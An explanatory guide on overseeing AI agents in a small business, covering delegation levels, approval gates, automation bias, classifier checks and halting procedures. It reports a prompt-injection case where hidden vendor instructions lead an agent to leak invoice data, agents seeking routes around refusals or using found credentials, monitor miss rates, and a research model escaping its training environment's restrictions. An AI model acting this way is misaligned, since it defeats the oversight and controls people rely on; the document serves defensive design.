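*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for mixed teams of people and AI, treats verifiability as a separate factor and bars AI from high-consequence work if people cannot readily verify the result. The rule above partly covers this through detection time. If nobody at the shop can tell that a result is wrong, the mistake may go unnoticed indefinitely, so the action fails the check in step 2. Approval by the same people would offer little protection, so the shop should consider level 1 or leave the AI out.

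The rule gives only an upper limit on the level of delegation. Cuneo and colleagues warn against deriving a level mechanically from a risk score, and a law or contract may require a person's approval even when every check passes.

### Promotion, expiry and demotion

In the SANS article, Zeltser suggests that an agent can start with a person approving each action and gain autonomy when its record supports the change. The organisation writes down beforehand what would end the arrangement, such as the agent removing two legitimate messages in a quarter. This helps because a manager who relies on the agent will be tempted to excuse the second mistake.

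Bara sets more detailed conditions for moving an agent through four tiers. The agent must spend at least three work cycles in the first tier, five in the second and eight in the third before it can move up. It must also have an acceptable error rate and no critical errors, and the team needs the staff to run the checks that the next tier requires. Demotion is much faster. One critical error or a high error rate in two consecutive cycles is enough, and any team member can demote the agent without formal approval. The person who notices a mistake is often junior, and a wrong demotion usually causes only some delay.

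Bara says his thresholds are estimates that still need testing. Counting cycles is a further weakness, because an agent might do 80 tasks in eight two-week cycles, or 8,000.

Like Holmström, the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) requires new evidence before any expansion of an agent's authority. It also applies this requirement to the agent's scope, tools and autonomy.

Zeltser also wants every grant of autonomy to end on a set date. The shop could set its approval gate to switch on automatically when the grant expires, which would return the agent to level 2. The agent would stop completely only when its mandate expired.

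Software can also lower the level during an emergency. Reavis suggests that an AI that normally acts within limits could start asking for approval before every action if it behaved oddly or during a security incident. Staff would then have to review each action. If the shop's agent handled 200 contact changes a week on its own, a drop to level 2 would give the clerk 200 approvals a week, so the shop would need to get her help or accept slower updates.

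### How many error-free runs are enough?

A track record supports only a limited claim about an agent's error rate. If the agent makes a mistake in a fraction *p* of its runs, the chance of *n* runs without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim an error rate under *p* with 95 per cent confidence, the shop needs enough mistake-free runs to bring that chance to 5 per cent or less. For an error rate of 1 per cent, it needs at least 299 runs, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.0495.

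| Claimed error rate | Error-free runs needed | Time at ten runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 per cent | 59 | 6 days |
| Under 1 per cent | 299 | 30 days |
| Under 0.1 per cent | 2,995 | 300 days |

An agent with a true error rate of 1 per cent per run would still pass the 299-run test about one time in twenty, so a company that tested twenty such agents should expect about one to pass by luck.

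The shop also has to fix the number of runs in advance. If it restarted the count after every mistake, even a poor agent would eventually produce 299 clean runs in a row. A test that allowed one mistake would need 473 runs to support the same claim.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and alike. Three hundred requests from the same four suppliers are weak evidence of how the agent will handle a fifth that sends its details as a photograph. Mistakes may also come in groups, for example when the agent mishandles one supplier's unusual form every time.

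Cuneo and colleagues point out that an absence of incidents means something only if the organisation would have detected them. If reviewers miss half of the agent's mistakes, the shop needs 598 apparently clean runs to claim an error rate under 1 per cent. At level 2 it should also count what the agent proposed before the clerk corrected it. Otherwise the record measures the agent and the clerk together, even though the agent would work without the clerk after promotion.

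Rare actions may never produce enough evidence. If suppliers change their bank accounts twice a month, 299 runs would take more than twelve years. The shop could test the agent on invented requests, but these would cover only the cases their writers thought of. Leaving such actions at level 2 is more sensible, since two approvals a month take little time.

A model update weakens the evidence because the new model may make different mistakes. Zeltser reopens the decision after a significant model change because the old model's record justified the agent's autonomy. The World Economic Forum similarly wants test results tied to a specific system configuration. The shop could keep its 300 old requests with the correct answers and run them through the new model before switching. This would reveal some new mistakes in an afternoon, but not how the new model handles requests unlike the old ones.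 If a vendor hosts the agent, the shop should ask for advance notice of updates.

### Fixed levels or a continuous weight?

With fixed levels, an agent's authority changes abruptly. An agent that still needs approval after 298 clean runs may act alone after 299. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes adjusting the AI's influence continually with Bayesian statistics, which revise an estimate as new evidence arrives.

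Dixon's policy combines the AI's recommendation with one from a method that the organisation has already validated:

**decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation**

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an AI recommends putting 40 per cent of a fund into shares and the reference method recommends 20 per cent. With α at 0.25, the fund puts 25 per cent into shares. The policy sets α according to how reliable the AI has been, how uncertain the situation is and how serious a mistake could be. It also accounts for later decisions, using a method for planning when some relevant facts are hidden. The AI's stated confidence is one input, but Dixon does not equate it with trust.

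Dixon used simulations and historical market data to compare the policy with five simpler ones, including a fixed weight and a confidence threshold. All had the same information and objective. Dixon's policy scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, the best policy was Bayesian shrinkage, which immediately moves the decision towards the reference method. The score measured the objective that Dixon's policy was designed to optimise, which gave it an advantage over simple rules.

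The method suits decisions about quantities, such as how much to invest or how many lamps to order. It does not suit a change to Brightwell's bank account number, because the shop must either make the whole change or leave the number as it is. It also needs a reference recommendation for every decision, so the clerk would have to do the work on supplier records as well. Fixed levels are easier to enforce, since software can grant or withhold permission to change a field, and staff know whether to expect a request for approval.

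Bayesian estimates can still help an organisation decide when to change a level. Suppose the shop begins by treating every possible error rate as equally likely. After 300 clean runs, the probability that the rate is under 1 per cent is about 95 per cent. If the model then changes and the shop counts the old runs as only 100, the probability falls to about 64 per cent, and the shop needs roughly 200 more clean runs to bring it back to 95. The size of the discount is a matter of judgement, but discounting lets the shop keep some of the old evidence without treating the two models as the same. The agent can work at level 2 during the new runs, after which the head of purchasing can decide whether to restore level 3.

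## Human approval: when a gate protects and when it does not

When an agent works at level 2, the purchasing clerk must accept or refuse each change to a supplier's bank account. This protects the shop only if she recognises a bad request and her refusal stops it. In experiments published in 2026, people approved many requests they should have refused, and what they saw on the screen strongly affected their decisions.

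### One approval, step by step

An approval starts when the agent requests an action that a person must check. IMDA recommends checks for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything a user wants to see first. Software can easily recognise a change to a bank account. Unusual behaviour is harder to define, but a simple rule can catch some cases, such as a request about a supplier the email never mentioned.

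One approval may also cover later actions. In CodeBuddy, the Chinese company Tencent's coding agent, permission to edit files lasts for a session, while permission to run a command can last for a project. CodeBuddy can still require approval again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious. Every change to a supplier's bank account needs fresh approval, because a genuine change last month is no evidence that this month's is genuine.

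The clerk then sees the request, which may not contain the facts she needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. To spot the problem, a reviewer would have to know what the user allowed and where the file's contents came from.

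For a new Brightwell account, the screen could show the old and new account numbers, the sender's address beside the one on file, the date of the last change to Brightwell's phone number, and the next payment due. The software should take these facts from the email and the accounts system, not from the agent's summary, which will repeat a fraudster's false claims if the agent has relied on them.

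The reviewer also needs time. If a larger company sends one person 300 requests in a four-hour shift, she has 48 seconds for each, without a break. If 30 of them require a five-minute phone call, the calls take two and a half hours, which leaves 20 seconds for each of the other 270. In TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, an executive at the software company Basware argues that people given a few hundred unexplained recommendations by lunchtime are only clicking. He wants reviewers to know why each case reached them and to be free to say no.

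When a reviewer refuses a change, the system should leave the record as it was and tell the agent why. The refusal should also cover other routes to the same result, or the agent might add the new account as a second one for the same supplier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a limit on such attempts by the company's coding agent. When an automated check blocks an action, the agent may look for a safer way to proceed, but after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session it has to stop and ask a person. The shop could similarly lock a supplier's record after two refusals. IMDA recommends denying the action by default if no reviewer is available, so an unanswered request should never go through just because time has run out.

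Finally, as in the test for the fictional banking assistant, the software must carry out exactly what the clerk approved. Files make this harder, because a file's contents can change while its name stays the same. Hossain and colleagues therefore tie each approval to the exact tool, file and recipient, and check again if any of them changes. The accounts software can do this by storing the request, showing the clerk the stored copy and executing that copy once. For a file, it can also store a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents that no longer matches if they change.

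*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a person in the loop is not a meaningful control if she gets the wrong evidence or is consulted after the change that matters. If the accounts software updates Brightwell's record first and requests the clerk's approval afterwards, she is auditing the change rather than approving it, and the agent is really at level 3 or 4.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

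The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. A clerk with this bias might accept the first request of the morning because the agent is usually right. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes with answering too many requests, and it might lead the clerk to accept the two-hundredth without reading it.

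In a randomised experiment described in the report, 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. An approval screen can create the same problem if reviewers can accept a change with one click but must give a written reason to refuse it. IMDA suggests requiring a written justification for either decision when the risk is high, which at least makes the effort equal.

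Expertise makes reviewers less likely to accept a wrong suggestion, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so these figures are not error rates for hospitals.

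Other research suggests that the bias is weaker when people do their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that matched their work, while many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the outcome. A purchasing clerk who has dealt with Brightwell for years may therefore do better than the participants in most experiments, though nobody has measured this.

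People can miss errors even when they check carefully. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected their agents' output, but never obtained the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, though their success in finding defects varied widely. It is therefore more useful to tell the clerk which check to make than to tell her to be careful. For a bank account, the check is the call to the number on file.

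Too many prompts can also lead people to switch off the gate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. The sample contains only reported cases of harm, so it cannot show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

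### Three experiments with approval requests

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers and gave each of them one of four approval screens. Each volunteer made twelve decisions, six of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
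| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and the benefit of arranging them is less certain. After adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers also expected trouble more than most employees would. Even so, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests with the best screen. All four median times were below 48 seconds, so the reviewer with 300 requests could work at the volunteers' pace and still approve many unsafe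 ones.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40 per cent of those seven actions. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, about eight seconds each.

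An approval in Yan's study was not always a mistake, because a participant might have welcomed the lounge pass. People also distinguished between the actions. In the group that approved everything, 88 per cent let the assistant call the airport, but only 21 per cent let it announce their trip publicly. The study therefore shows that approval does not keep an agent to its assigned task, but it does not show how often people accept something they would regret.

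Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but it might also mean that the fastest clickers reached the most prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was assessing a feature of its own product. An independent repeat with employees would therefore be valuable.

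### How often a person is involved at all

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. About 80 per cent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of calls, and only 0.8 per cent of calls appeared to be irreversible.

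Anthropic's own model, Claude, made these classifications from the context of each call. Manual checks showed that it sometimes identified a person where there was none, so Anthropic treats the estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. A person counted as "involved" may not have approved the action or read anything about it. But some customers may have reviewed the work later, where Anthropic could not observe it.

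The sample covers one supplier in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Agents that make many calls count more heavily than those that finish a job in a few. The 0.8 per cent is therefore an average across actions, not across organisations. A coding agent may edit files all day without doing anything irreversible, while the shop's refund agent ends every case by emailing the customer, which can't be undone.

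### Improving the gate

The organisation can require approval only for costly or irreversible actions if there are few of them. If only 60 of the 300 requests in the four-hour shift involved bank accounts, payments or similar risks, the reviewer would have four minutes for each. The other 240 requests would still need software limits and a way to undo mistakes.

However, people do not always become stricter when they receive fewer requests. In a second group in Yan's study, a model allowed eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants approved 46 per cent of the seven, no better than the group that had to review everything. The result shows that a warning can reach the right person and still have no effect, but it does not rule out a benefit over a full shift, because eighteen prompts may be too few to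 cause much fatigue.

A third group set its own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it or make the agent ask first. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions they were asked about. An organisation that never wants an agent to email the customer list should forbid it outright, because a tired employee might approve the request.

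The evidence shown with each request should help the reviewer check the proposal, not just support it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. This complicates IMDA's suggestion that requests include a confidence score. The clerk can compare two email addresses shown side by side, whereas a statement that the agent is 96 per cent confident gives her a reason to accept. Hossain and colleagues link each statement on their screen to the recorded events behind it and mark where evidence is missing.

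Seeded test cases measure whether reviewers catch mistakes. The shop could occasionally give the clerk an invented request with a suspicious bank account and record her decision. Accepting it must have no effect, as in Anthropic's experiment. Even if the clerk catches ten out of ten, the shop can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that she misses fewer than 26 per cent of such cases. The shop should also vary the tests, or she may learn to recognise them instead of fraud.

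A second reviewer can check a sample of real decisions, preferably without seeing what the first reviewer decided. Random sampling is a slow way to find rare errors. If three of the 300 approvals in a shift are wrong and the second reviewer rechecks fifteen at random, the chance that the sample includes any of the three is only about one in seven. It is better to recheck every large payment and a small random selection of the rest.

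### What a low override rate means

IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes (the override rate) and how long they take to respond. It warns that a low override rate or a quick response may mean that reviewers are approving without thinking.

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which put the figure at 93 per cent in an earlier post. The company takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. A careful reviewer would approve those too. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they engage with some requests. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance.

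Suppose two clerks each refuse 3 per cent of requests. The first works with an agent that is wrong 3 per cent of the time, and she catches every mistake. The second works with an agent that is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and she catches 15 per cent of its mistakes. They have the same override rate, but the second clerk approves 17 bad requests in every hundred. Seeded cases would reveal the difference, as would a thorough second review.

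Response times are easier to interpret when the proper check has a minimum length. Six seconds may be enough to review a spelling correction carefully, but it is too short to include a phone call about a new bank account. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. Somebody should read their cases before drawing conclusions, because the person who refuses most often may be the only one who makes phone calls to check. If managers set a target for refusals, staff can meet it by rejecting harmless requests.

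### Should software replace the approver?

Claude Code now starts interactive sessions in "auto mode" on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In this mode, a second AI model called a classifier checks potentially harmful actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous or outside the user's request. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision.

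Anthropic has a strong argument for the change. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. Among real sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

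An automated check can work without another AI model. Hossain and colleagues built one that records which data each file came from and compares the pending action with the user's restrictions. It cut successful simulated attacks against one agent from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. But it needs complete records. When some were missing and the check blocked every uncertain case, the agent completed only 77 per cent of legitimate tasks.

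Critics object that an organisation may be unable to explain or control what an AI classifier allows. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, accepts that constant permission requests are a heavy burden but criticises AI-based checks for their low transparency and accountability. It calls for enforcement that gives the same answer every time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they work, because tests cannot cover every possible sequence of actions and reviewing the results afterwards misses errors.

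Anthropic's engineers also reported that the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses they examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The engineers write that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

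The two sides are partly comparing the classifier with different people. It did far better than testers who clicked through prompts, but nobody has compared it with a clerk who phones the supplier. The experiment does show that an inattentive person adds little, since the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier let through. A person adds more when she can find out something the software cannot, such as whether Brightwell really changed banks.

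In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer uses auto mode for all his own coding but returns to manual review when the work affects other teams. The shop could divide the work according to what each check can establish. Software would reject any request from an address that differs from the one on file, and the clerk would phone about the rest. Hossain and colleagues similarly suggest that when software lacks the evidence to decide a case, it could send the case to a person and list what is missing.

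## Who can halt it, and what a halt must reach

An approval gate lets a person refuse one request at a time. It does not help when the refund agent makes mistakes in work it is allowed to do without approval, for instance by refunding £40 every minute for lamps that arrived intact. Someone then has to stop the agent, and the last of the five questions is who that person is.

In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance*, Adobe's head of AI and data governance claims that most leaders of large companies cannot say who is responsible for shutting down a harmful model, though the article gives no figures. Automatic stops seem to be rare. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance. In it, 11 per cent said they automatically block an agent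 that steps outside its job, while 38 per cent wait for a person to approve the action and 24 per cent only log it.

### The named role

Authority to stop the agent should belong to a post, because people resign and go on holiday. The record needs the post, its current holder, at least one deputy and a phone number for each, so that whoever notices a problem knows whom to ring. Between them, these people have to cover every hour the agent runs. Running around the clock means 168 hours a week, more than four full-time employees can cover at 40 hours each. A small organisation can put people on call, or drop the agent to level 2 or switch it off when nobody is available.

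The holder also needs written grounds for stopping, or she may lose time deciding whether the case is serious enough. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the internet restrictions of its training environment and reached an outside chatbot. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, which OpenAI said led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

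A default for doubtful cases shortens that kind of discussion. OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The shop could set a similar rule for its refund agent, perhaps with a limit of ten minutes. Other grounds for stopping it might be a refund to the wrong person, an attempt to use a forbidden tool, or reaching the daily refund limit before noon. The holder would have to stop the agent on any of these grounds, but she should remain free to stop it on other suspicions too.

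Missing information is also a reason to stop an agent, because nobody would know if it malfunctioned while its monitor was down. On 16 October 2026, NIST published a voluntary guide, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, with the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. "Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for the most advanced AI. The guide is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents, though the agencies say some practices may also suit those that deploy them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering as well as for unintended activity.

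The shop should not copy the guide's definition of an incident. The agencies count only significant "uninstructed" actions, which leaves out anything an agent does because of a prompt injection. TechRadar's contributor from Mitiga calls this a blind spot. The distinction helps researchers who want to know whether an agent departed from its task without outside influence. But the person stopping a stream of wrong refunds cannot tell at that moment whether the agent misread the complaints or followed a customer's hidden instruction, and she should stop the refunds either way.

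Finally, the holder needs the technical means to log in from her own phone and halt the agent without help. If she has to ask an engineer to do it, the engineer holds stop-authority in practice. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* points out that when a supplier hosts the agent, it may be unclear whether the supplier or the customer's head of IT has the authority to halt it. The shop can partly settle this by making sure the holder can disable the agent's accounts in the shop's own systems, which needs no action from the supplier.

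The contract should cover the rest. In Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority*, the attorney Arthur Sidney warns US federal agencies that weak contracts may leave them without usable logs or the right to intervene. He also wants someone in each agency to be able to halt a system or narrow its use without waiting for legal, procurement, technical and managerial reviews. A shop has fewer reviews, but waiting for one manager to answer her phone can delay a halt just as long.

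### Independence and blame

At Adobe, every AI system has a named owner, and a central steering committee with escalation authority reports to the trust and security organisation instead of the product team. This is meant to keep anyone who can refuse a product from reporting to someone who benefits from its launch. The article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East argues that ethics officers and governance councils elsewhere can usually flag a problem and recommend a stop, but the decision stays with someone who must ship products and meet revenue targets.

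The reasoning is sound even for a small business. A customer service manager whose bonus depends on closing complaints quickly has a reason to keep the refund agent running on a busy Monday. But the description of Adobe's arrangement comes from the person who runs it and includes no case in which the committee stopped a profitable system. A committee also takes time to convene, so it is better suited to deciding on a restart than to responding in the first ten minutes of a fault, when one person has to be able to act.

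A shop with twelve employees has no trust and security organisation, but it can give authority to stop the agent to someone whose pay does not depend on it, such as the bookkeeper. The shop should promise her in writing that nobody will penalise her for a stop made in good faith. The promise has to cover unnecessary stops, because if her manager complains about a false alarm, she will probably wait longer the next time.

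One objection to naming a person is that she becomes a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system she barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The bookkeeper could become one if the agent pays out thousands of pounds overnight and hers is the only name on the form.

The shop can reduce the danger by recording who answers for what. The finance director, who granted the mandate, answers for its limits. Whoever runs the agent answers for its errors and for the alarms that should reveal them. The bookkeeper answers only for whether she acted on the written grounds when an alarm reached her. The objection is still correct if the named person has a title but no working login, so the shop should not enter her name until she has halted the agent in a drill.

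In *AI kill switch no silver bullet*, Popovski argues on behalf of the Governance Institute of Australia that a "big red button" mentality draws attention away from the measures that keep agents from misbehaving, such as least privilege, testing before deployment, monitoring and clear accountability. He sees the kill switch as a last resort.

Popovski is right about the order of work. A daily refund limit works even before anyone notices a fault, which a stop cannot do, so a shop with one free afternoon should set the limit first. But preventive measures fail, as the deletion of PocketOS's database showed, and Popovski himself wants fail-safe mechanisms for high-risk systems. The danger is that a manager treats the stop button as a reason to grant wider permissions. The rule for delegation levels avoids this by lowering an agent's level when nobody can stop it, without ever raising the level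 because somebody can.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include AI for listed uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts. The definition probably covers an agent that rejects job applications but not a refund agent.

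Article 14 covers the system's design and applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. People must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard its output and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. The system must then stop in a safe state.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and, in most cases, keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

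An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, the questionnaire will set a stricter standard for stopping a system. Article 26 requires the people who oversee a system to have authority, but it does not require that they be allowed to stop it without asking anyone or that they have deputies for nights and weekends.

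US Congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. IT Brew reports that the bill would require companies that build the most powerful systems to keep a working way to shut them down, and that a Senate bill announced in September also proposes an "emergency button". Both proposals address developers, so if one became law, the shop would still need its own way to stop a refund agent. A developer is unlikely to shut down a model for all its customers because of one shop's wrong refunds.

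### A halt, step by step

Suppose the bookkeeper decides at 14:00 that the agent must stop. The following order is a synthesis.

1. **Stop new actions.** The harness refuses every further tool call, from this agent and from any copies of it.
2. **Cancel queued work and sub-agents.** Someone removes pending refunds, held emails, scheduled tasks and automatic retries, and ends every task that the agent has passed to another.
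3. **Revoke credentials.** Each system stops accepting the agent's keys and tokens, including any that it found for itself.
4. **Preserve the logs.** Someone copies the records of the agent and of the systems it used before anything overwrites them.
5. **Move the work to people.** Staff receive the new complaints and a list of the half-finished ones.
6. **Decide who may restart.** The agent stays off until the people with that authority have checked the repair.

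A halt should work even if the model ignores an instruction to stop or never receives it, so telling the model to stop is not the first step. Homeland Security Newswire points out that such an instruction does little if the AI can keep using its tools.

After stopping an agent, someone also has to cancel the actions it has already submitted. This second step is easy to miss because the agent looks idle. Suppose the payment system accepted three refunds from the agent at 13:58 and will pay them at 17:00. It has already checked the agent's credential, so revoking that credential at 14:05 does not stop the payments. Someone has to cancel them from another account, and needs access to that account before the emergency.

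Revoking credentials should come first if the agent is acting outside the harness, for example with a token it found in a file. Participants in a May NIST workshop on AI incidents warned that isolating a single machine may not contain an agent that can reach several tools and services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also said credential revocation needs more attention.

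The bookkeeper should disable the agent's accounts instead of deleting them, since some systems delete an account's history with it. The workshop participants also noted that an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators may not be able to reproduce the incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies' guide recommends keeping rejected actions and tool calls too. For the shop, a list of refused refunds might show that the agent had been testing the limit for days.

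Half-finished cases need a person's attention straight away. One customer may have received a refund but no email, and another may have received an email about a refund that never left the queue. If staff handle all the open complaints again, they may pay the first customer twice. Records from the payment and mail systems show what has already happened in each case.

Restarting should be harder than stopping, because a premature restart can repeat the whole incident, while an unnecessary stop delays some refunds. The bookkeeper can therefore act alone to stop the agent, but the finance director restarts it only after someone has tested the repair. The agencies' guide is stricter and recommends resuming only when senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. According to the National Law Review, the guide also recommends that organisations check the monitors, logs, network restrictions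 and shutdown mechanisms before restarting, and record the risk they have accepted.

The guide suggests replaying the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it. The shop can do this by sending the recorded refund requests to a test version of the payment system, which should refuse them. This works even if the model doesn't repeat its mistake.

### When stopping does harm

Stopping an agent abruptly can leave its work in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. If a broadband provider's agent is changing the settings on forty routers and someone halts it after twenty, the two halves of the network may no longer work together. An agent halted while moving stock records between two databases may have removed items from one without adding them to the other.

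IT Brew notes that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that rely on it. A hospital that uses an agent to pass urgent messages to doctors would need staff ready to take over before it cut the agent off. If the agent was sending messages to the wrong doctors, though, the hospital would not need to wait, because each misdirected message might do more harm than a delayed one.

The organisation should decide beforehand how each workflow can stop safely. For router changes, a safe stop might mean finishing the current router, starting no others and restoring the old settings. For refunds, the agent can stop between any two tool calls, provided half-finished cases go to staff. The holder should still be able to stop a workflow immediately when the next action could do more damage than an unfinished job.

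She can also stop only part of the agent's work. If the refund agent sends customers the wrong policy, she can withdraw its permission to send email and spend money but still let it look up orders for staff. It also helps to divide multiple agents into small groups, as Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends in IT Brew, so that a fault in one group is no reason to shut down the others.

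Some stops are too risky for one person to order on a suspicion. The FBI's 90-day Countershift campaign urges security teams to decide who can approve actions that may interrupt critical services (Mboizi, 2026, *FBI Countershift Pushes for Faster Cyber Response*). Requiring approval seems to conflict with a right to stop an agent without anyone's consent. A hospital could reconcile the two by letting the person on duty pause the agent and move its messages to staff, while a second named person decides whether to shut down the messaging system. Both people would have to be reachable at any hour.

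### What a delay costs

A rough estimate can show whether a stop is fast enough:

**loss = actions per minute × minutes to detect, decide and take effect × unrecoverable cost per action**

Detection runs from the first wrong action until a person notices it or a monitor flags it. The decision runs from then until someone gives the order to halt. Taking effect runs from the order until the last action, including any queued, has ended. The unrecoverable cost is what remains, on average, after the organisation has repaired what it can. The formula is a synthesis.

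Suppose the refund agent has no daily limit and pays one wrong refund of £40 every minute. The shop later recovers a quarter of the money, so it loses £30 per refund. Staff notice after 45 minutes, the manager takes 20 minutes to decide, and the halt takes one more minute to take effect. The wrong refunds therefore continue for 66 minutes, and the shop loses £1,980.

| Change | Minutes of wrong refunds | Loss |
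|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | £1,980 |
| The halt takes effect in 10 seconds | About 65 | £1,955 |
| The bookkeeper may decide alone, in 2 minutes | 48 | £1,440 |
| A monitor raises the alarm after 5 minutes | 26 | £780 |
| The payment system stops at £600 a day | 15 | £450 |

Each row changes only one thing. The daily limit saves the most. Giving someone clear authority to order a halt saves £540 and costs almost nothing, while a faster switch saves £25.

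The shop can also work backwards from the loss it can afford. If that is £300, it has ten minutes in all. If a manager needs 20 minutes to decide, no alarm would be fast enough, so the shop needs a lower limit or software that stops the agent automatically. An automatic stop will sometimes be wrong, but a person can review it afterwards while the agent does no further harm.

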